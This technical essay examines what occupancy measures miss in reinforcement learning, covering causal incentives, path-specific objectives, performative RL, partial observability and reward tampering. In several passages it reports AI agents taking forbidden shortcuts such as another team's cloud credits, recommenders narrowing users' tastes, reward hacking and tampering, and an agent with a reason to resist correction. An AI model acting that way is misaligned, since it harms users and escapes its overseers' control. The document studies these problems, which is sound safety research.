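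In Laroche and colleagues' example, an agent repeats one action exactly n times and then stops. With n = 10 and γ = 0.9, the Markov policy with the same discounted visits stops with probability 5.1% at every step. It repeats the action 18.7 times on average, and sometimes not at all.

The theorem lets researchers treat records from many doctors with different habits as if one Markov policy had produced them. But a policy that imitates demonstrators by matching their visits can still behave differently from them. Suppose three quarters of demonstrators never enter B and the rest go there immediately and stay. A Markov policy that matches their visits exactly ends up in B in every run. A penalty on the difference in visits wouldn't prevent this, because the difference is zero.

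Three kinds of safety requirement are affected:

- **Risk.** In the quarter of runs with the most time in B, the agent spends on average 0.57 of its time there under gradual crossing and 0.80 under the coin flip. No function of occupancy can prefer one to the other on these grounds.
- **Irreversibility.** If the first visit to B does permanent damage, what matters is how many runs ever enter it. Visits give only a lower bound. A run can spend at most 0.81 of its time in B, so at least 0.2/0.81 = 24.7% of runs must enter, but the true figure could be 100%.
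- **"Never" requirements.** Visits do express a total ban, because every step has positive weight and zero visits to B therefore mean that the agent enters it with probability zero. They don't express a tolerance such as "in at most 30% of runs", which the coin flip meets and gradual crossing doesn't.

### Single runs and averages

Even when a goal is a function of visits, it matters whether the function applies to the average of many runs or to each run separately. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) points out that work on convex objectives usually applies them to the average, although a robot or a trading strategy may get only one real run. The choice makes no difference for ordinary reward or for limits on expected cost, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

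The entropy of a policy's average visits can be much higher than the average entropy of its individual runs. The policy that spreads its visits evenly over Off, A and B has an entropy of 1.31 nats by the first measure. But a third of its runs go straight to Off and visit neither A nor B, and the average entropy of its individual runs is only about 0.64 nats. Alternating between A and B gives 0.95 nats in every run, almost the highest possible for a single run. An agent that maximises the entropy of its average visits therefore explores less in a typical run than one that alternates.

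Mutti and colleagues computed the best policies under both readings in three tiny environments, for exploration, imitation and a risk-averse investment problem. The best single-run policies were deterministic and used the agent's history. In the six-step exploration task, such a policy visited the three states equally often in every run. The policy that was optimal for the average over runs chose actions randomly in all three states, so some of its runs were uneven.

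They also bound how much an agent can lose over n runs by optimising for the average instead. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the possible loss matters most when n is small. They remark that the difference fades in infinite-horizon problems. This is plausible when every run settles into the same long-run frequencies, but it fails with discounting or irreversible moves. In the four-state example, runs last forever and can still differ completely. Milosevic and Scherf cite 2025 work by Santos and colleagues on the infinite-horizon case.

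### Comparing ways to state a goal

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ranking the other can.

In their ranking, functions of occupancy are exactly as expressive as functions of the full probability distribution over runs. Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. For these policies, the occupancy measure determines the action probabilities in every state the agent visits, and therefore the distribution over runs. The result doesn't cover the coin-flip example, where the policy isn't stationary because the agent has to remember how the coin landed.

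For stationary policies, one can therefore express "enter B in at most 30% of runs" as a function of occupancy, but not as a convex constraint. Staying in A forever meets the requirement, and so does going to A in 30% of runs and then on to B. Averaging the occupancies of these two policies gives the occupancy of a stationary policy that goes to A in 65% of runs and always crosses to B eventually, so it enters B in 65% of runs and breaks the limit. The set of permitted occupancies is therefore not convex, and the methods for convex MDPs no longer guarantee a solution.

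Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about a run, such as "the agent eventually enters B". An objective in this language is the probability that a statement is true. Suppose one policy crosses from A to B with probability one in a million per step and then stays, while another never crosses. The example statement is true with probability 1 under the first policy and 0 under the second. Yet the two policies' visits to B differ by only 0.000008, so any fixed discounted reward gives them almost equal scores. Subramani and colleagues prove in general that discounted rewards can't produce such jumps in score, while temporal logic and long-run average reward can.

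Temporal logic has the opposite weakness. Each statement is either true or false of a run, so it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment. Long-run average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only early in a run, including damage. A curved function of the expected return can express "achieve this outcome with probability at least one half, and don't care beyond that", which no score for individual runs can express. Subramani and colleagues found no option that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise. For example, to match functions of occupancy by combining separate rewards, a designer may need one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 10 million rewards with 1,000 states and 10 actions.

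### Adding history to the state

Visits can distinguish more behaviours if the state includes more of the past. The smallest addition is a flag that records whether the agent has ever entered B, which at most doubles the number of states. With discounting, however, the flag doesn't separate gradual crossing from the coin flip. The discounted share of first entries into B is 0.02 in both cases, because the many late entries under gradual crossing weigh as much as the few early ones under the coin flip. Separating them requires counting first entries without discounting, which gives 1 per run for gradual crossing and 0.247 for the coin flip. The task reward still uses γ = 0.9, so a single occupancy measure no longer covers both the reward and this count.

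Including the step number in the state avoids this problem. Visits to B at step 50 are then counted separately from visits at step 2, and rescaling each step's visits undoes the discount. Under gradual crossing, 79% of runs are in B at step 50, compared with 25% under the coin flip. This method requires a copy of every state for each step, or 200 states for 50 steps of the four-state example. A designer must also choose a last step, after which the requirement no longer applies.

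Goals that depend on a whole run may require its full history. Mutti and colleagues replace each state with the full sequence of states and actions that led to it, and reward the agent once at the end for how the run went. This makes the objective linear, so ordinary planning methods apply, but the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run. The four-state example has about 563 trillion possible histories after 50 steps. The main difficulty is planning rather than a lack of data. An agent that could solve the enlarged problem would have a total shortfall over N episodes that grows only in proportion to √N, if the objective were a weighted sum of known features.

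Often a summary of the history is enough. The reward machines in Subramani and colleagues' comparison keep a small memory of past events and let the reward depend on it. To keep every run within a limit on visits to B, the agent needs to track only how much of the limit it has used and the step number. For other goals, no short summary is enough. Pratticò and colleagues note that covering an environment within one run generally requires knowing which states the agent has already visited, and 30 rooms have about a billion possible sets of visited rooms. Irreversible damage is similarly difficult to track. A designer who worries about one vase can add a flag for whether it is broken, but each further object that might break can double the number of states, and the designer can't add flags for objects nobody thought of.

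## What do visit distributions leave out about why an agent acts?

Adding history to the state can distinguish policies that behave differently, but not agents that behave identically for different reasons. For example, a recommender system chooses posts for the users of a website. If users' tastes narrow while it runs, its visit distribution shows how soon and how often this happens, but not whether the narrowing is a means to more clicks or a side effect of showing popular posts.

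Suppose a user starts with broad tastes, and at each step the recommender shows either a mixed post or an outraged one. The first outraged post permanently narrows the user's tastes. Any user clicks on a mixed post with probability 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The table gives three possible sets of click rates for outraged posts.

| | By-product | Means | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate with broad tastes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
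| Click rate with narrow tastes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score for always showing outraged posts | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Best score if tastes could not change | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Best posts if tastes could not change | Outraged | Mixed | Outraged |

In every column, the only optimal policy is to always show outraged posts, so the occupancy measures are identical. The recommender spends 0.1 of the time showing outraged posts to a broad user and 0.9 showing them to a narrow one. But the "means" column is the only one where the recommender shows outraged posts because they narrow tastes. This difference appears in the click rates but not in the occupancy measures.

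Measuring how well a goal explains the behaviour doesn't help either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reviews a definition on which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming it maximises that function. On that definition, the recommender is fully goal-directed towards all three sets of click rates.

An agent can also act safely for the wrong reason. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in text versions of safety gridworlds. In one about interruption, models scored high on the hidden safety objective because they misunderstood the environment, not because they respected interruption on principle.

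### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents the variables in a decision problem as nodes and their direct influences as arrows. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to ask which variables an optimal agent has a reason to control.

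They define an instrumental control incentive by separating two effects of a decision. Let the agent's actual decision have all its usual effects, except that one variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. If this changes expected utility for every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on X:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

Both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes before deciding. To apply this to the recommender, we treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. If the recommender still shows outraged posts but the user has the broad tastes that mixed posts would have preserved, the score stays at 0.6 in the by-product column, falls from 0.76 to 0.4 in the means column, and falls from 0.78 to 0.6 in the bonus column. The recommender therefore has a control incentive on tastes in the last two columns.

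A diagram is often enough to rule out such an incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. In their recommender example, posts influence the user's later opinions, which influence clicks, so a control incentive on later opinions is possible. The user's original opinions also influence clicks, but the posts cannot change them, so a control incentive on original opinions is impossible.

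Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of the original user. Posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward. The model must predict the original user's clicks, however, and if its training data include clicks from users whose opinions earlier posts had changed, it may build those changes into its predictions. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered only that post.

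The graphical test cannot establish that an incentive exists or measure its strength. A path means only that some parameter values consistent with the diagram would create an incentive, and the effect in the actual environment might be zero. The test also requires someone to know the causal structure. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents in practice have to rely on the assumptions in a diagram because the full causal model is unavailable.

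### Removing the reason to change tastes

To penalise bad changes in taste, designers would first have to decide which tastes are good. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes removing the agent's incentive to influence tastes. The paper calls part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Political beliefs are one example.

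A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through a delicate state, such as tastes. The agent evaluates a plan as if tastes followed a course independent of its actions. Designers can obtain this course by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how tastes normally change, or freezing tastes at their current value. Freezing them is easiest, but it works best if tastes would change little anyway.

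In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent that plans as if the person's position can't change expects the short path to stay blocked, so it takes the long one. This second agent still takes the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason, so it responds to the person's position without trying to change it.

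This differs from a side-effect penalty, which discourages a change regardless of its cause. In the recommender example, freezing tastes makes mixed posts optimal in the means column. In the other two columns, the recommender keeps showing outraged posts, and tastes narrow as before. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

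In their simulation, a population of neural networks recommended articles, and users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Training with path-specific objectives reduced the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted because accurate recommendations repeatedly showed people the same topics, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

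### Cutting the path and solving again

A defender of visit distributions can run much the same test with linear programs. Freezing the user's tastes changes the transition probabilities, which gives new flow constraints and a new occupancy polytope. The defender then solves the program again and compares the optimal visits to state-action pairs with those in the original model. They should compare which posts the agent shows, because tastes cannot change in the altered model whatever the agent does.

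This test identifies the means column, where the optimal posts change from outraged to mixed. It groups the bonus column with the by-product column, because outraged posts remain optimal in both. The test finds only influences that change the agent's choice, while an instrumental control incentive also includes influences that are useful but don't change it. Everitt and colleagues describe a related definition of intention, by Kleiman-Weiner and others, in which nodes are deleted from a diagram to find the ones that determine the optimal policy.

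The optimal scores also show how much the influence raises the best score, which the diagram alone could not. Freezing tastes lowers the best score by 0.26 in the means column and 0.18 in the bonus column, and does not change it in the by-product column.

However, besides a record of visits, the repair needs the reward function, a state divided into separate variables, and a model of what would happen if posts affected everything except tastes. Experiments cannot generally supply that model. For example, a good recommendation might make a user visit the site more often, which then affects both the user's tastes and the number of clicks. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in their setting, experiments alone cannot separate these two paths for effects more than one step ahead. Designers therefore need a simulator or further causal assumptions.

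For a language model agent, testers can change the real environment instead of a model of it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic computer tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits. The shortcut was permitted in two versions of the tasks, but was useful for the task in only one of them. Models took it in about 8% of runs when it was useful and 0.5% when it wasn't, so its usefulness was probably part of the reason they took it.

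In another comparison, the researchers forbade the shortcut, and its use rose from 4 of 210 runs to 37 when they blocked the official route. Across all versions, two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. These comparisons show that the models respond to incentives within a task but, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge, not which longer-term goals, if any, explain the responses.

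### States the agent never reaches

If the four-state agent always goes to Off, its visits don't determine what it would do in A and B. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) treats policies with the same occupancy as one point. This is appropriate for computing expected losses, but less so for analyzing an agent that might reach an unexpected state.

Suppose the move to Off fails in 1% of runs and leaves the agent in A. One policy then stays in A, while another moves to the dangerous state B and never leaves. The two policies have identical visit distributions if the move never fails. With the 1% failure rate, the second policy spends an average of only 0.0081 of its time in B across all runs, but 0.81 in the runs where the move fails.

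A visit distribution does not determine what an agent would do in states it never visits, so mathematicians often fill in the policy there by convention. Li and colleagues assign equal probabilities to all actions in unvisited states, as do Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. This convention gives each visit distribution a single policy, but it is not a prediction of what the agent would do.

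A better repair is to ensure that every policy visits every state. Müller and Montúfar (2021) assume this in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, and giving every state some starting weight guarantees it. The visit distribution then determines the policy in every state. But with a starting weight of 1% in A, the dangerous policy adds only 0.009 to average visits to B. To judge how an agent acts after a fault, we need a separate visit distribution for each starting state, as in the successor representation.

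Someone still has to put a trained agent in those states and watch what it does, because further training may not reach them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters got stuck in locally rewarding strategies during reinforcement learning before they had encountered the safe one. Prompting them to explore did not solve the problem.

### Other agents may respond

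An MDP treats other agents' behaviour as a fixed part of its transition probabilities. Suppose that in the four-state example, the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for each step it stays in A, nothing for trying the door to B, and 1 for each step in B. An operator learns the agent's policy and locks the door if the agent plans to use it.

If designers collect data while the agent stays in A, they find the door open. The optimal policy in the linear program is then to go to B, with 0.81 of visits there and a score of 0.81. Once they deploy this policy, the operator locks the door, and the agent keeps trying it and scores 0. Retraining with the door locked makes staying in A optimal again, so the operator unlocks the door and the cycle repeats.

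*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when the environment changes in response to a policy, running the policy recovered from an occupancy measure may no longer reproduce that measure. Here, the planned visits to B are 0.81 and the actual visits are zero.

If the operator reacted only after the agent had tried the door, we could add that event to the state and keep the transitions fixed. If the operator reacts to the policy itself, we need a different model, such as performative reinforcement learning, in which each policy has its own rewards and transition probabilities. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates. It is performatively optimal if no other policy scores higher when each is evaluated in the environment it creates.

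Even with one state, a stable policy, meaning one that is optimal for the rewards it produces, can get less reward than another policy. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy chooses action a with probability θ, and the rewards are 1/2 − εθ for action a and 1/2 + εθ for action b. Whenever θ is positive, b gives more reward, so the only stable policy always chooses b and averages 1/2 per step. A policy that chooses a with probability 1/4 averages 1/2 + ε/8, because sometimes choosing a raises the reward for b.

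Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable solution if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty on squared occupancies. With four states and γ = 0.9, their bound on the penalty weight exceeds 21,000 even if rewards and transitions each have a sensitivity of only 0.001. A penalty that large would far outweigh rewards between 0 and 1.

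Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the smoothness assumption and lets designers deploy a random mixture of policies. Global stability weights each possible improvement by how often the alternative policy would visit the state. Local stability instead uses the visits of the policies already deployed, so it can overlook a better route through states they rarely visit. Mandal's algorithm achieves local stability in any environment that responds to the deployed policies, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. But in one environment, a locally stable mixture exists while every mixture fails global stability by at least a fixed amount.

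*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the performative optimum instead. According to Mandal, such guarantees need additional regularity conditions.

Treating the user as a fixed environment also hides who influences whom. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose clicks don't always reflect her real interests, and a system that maximises engagement. If she plans far enough ahead, she can choose her behaviour to steer the system towards those interests. If her planning horizon is below a critical length, the system steers her towards its own objective.

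### When the agent cannot see the whole state

The occupancy polytope assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Suppose the four-state agent cannot tell A from B and has no memory. It must then cross with the same probability q in both. If it goes to A at the start, its visits to B are

0.81q / (0.1 + 1.8q).

The agent can stay in A with q = 0 or alternate between A and B with q = 1. It can't move to B and stay there, because that requires different actions in A and B, so its maximum visitation of B falls from 0.81 to 0.426.

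The restriction also adds a curved constraint:

x(A,stay) × x(B,cross) = x(A,cross) × x(B,stay).

Staying in A and alternating both satisfy the constraint, but the average of their occupancies does not. For that average, the left side is 0.45 × 0.213, while the right side is zero because neither policy ever stays in B. The reachable set is therefore not convex. Müller and Montúfar derive constraints of this kind in general and show that the linear program becomes a problem with a linear objective and polynomial constraints.

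Local search can now get stuck. Suppose each step of staying in A gives a reward of 1 and each crossing back from B gives 2. The score is 0.9 at q = 0, falls to about 0.58 at q = 0.2, and rises to 0.853 at q = 1. An algorithm that starts above 0.2 and makes small improvements ends at q = 1, which means alternating, although staying in A (q = 0) scores higher. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) works directly with the polynomial program.

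When an agent can't see its state, its best policy can also depend on where it starts. If only B gives reward, an agent that starts in B should always stay, while one that starts in A should always cross. An agent that could see its state would use the same policy in both cases, crossing from A and staying in B. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds this dependence, along with isolated local optima, in a geometric analysis that doesn't yet cover policies with memory.

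The natural fix is to give the agent memory. An agent that flips a coin on reaching A and remembers the result can achieve the equal blend. In this example, it could also remember its moves and work out where it is. More generally, one can replace the hidden state with the agent's belief, a probability for each possible state given everything it has observed. This makes the problem an MDP again, but usually one with infinitely many states. Finding the best policy with unlimited memory is undecidable for infinite horizons, so no algorithm can solve every case. A small fixed memory is more practical, but it brings back the curved constraints.

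### When the reward is part of the environment

The linear program treats the reward function as something outside the environment that the agent cannot change. In practice, rewards come from computer programs, sensors or people, and a capable agent might influence any of them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changing the implemented reward function from changing the information it receives. Rewriting the code that calculates a score changes the function, as does manipulating the people who train a reward model, while covering a sensor changes the function's input.

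*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a gridworld where stepping on certain tiles flips the reward's parameters between −1 and 1. We can represent this in an MDP by including the current parameters in the state, but the resulting visit distribution doesn't distinguish tampering with the reward from doing the task well.

For example, let the designers' reward be 0.5 per step in A and 0 in B. When the agent enters B, it overwrites its reward function, which then gives 1 per step. Going to B and staying there gives an observed score of 0.855, compared with 0.45 for staying in A. The linear program therefore selects going to B, just as it would if B contained useful work. Under the designers' reward, the agent scores only 0.045. To call this tampering, we need to know which reward the designers intended, or at least that the agent's action affects its reward by changing the reward function.

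Most proposed fixes cut that path, and Farquhar and colleagues show that several are path-specific objectives. One evaluates future states with the current reward function, which makes staying in A optimal again. Another uses the reward function that would have existed if the agent had followed a default policy. A third, decoupled approval, collects feedback on a different action from the one the agent took, so the action cannot corrupt its own evaluation.

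The first fix relies on the agent planning as though its reward function will stay the same. If it expected a correction to change its later behaviour but still judged the results by its current reward function, it would have a reason to prevent the correction. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that previous work on tampering often assumes that changes to the reward function don't directly affect the rest of the environment. This assumption would fail if, for example, an operator noticed the altered reward and changed the agent's task.

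An agent that can alter itself creates a further problem, because in an MDP the agent can freely choose its actions at every step. If entering B overwrites the agent's policy so that it always stays there, we can remove the choice from B and treat B like Off. If entering B gives the agent a new goal, its later actions may no longer maximise the original reward. We then have to model the altered agent as another agent, because the program over visits optimises one policy for one reward at every step.
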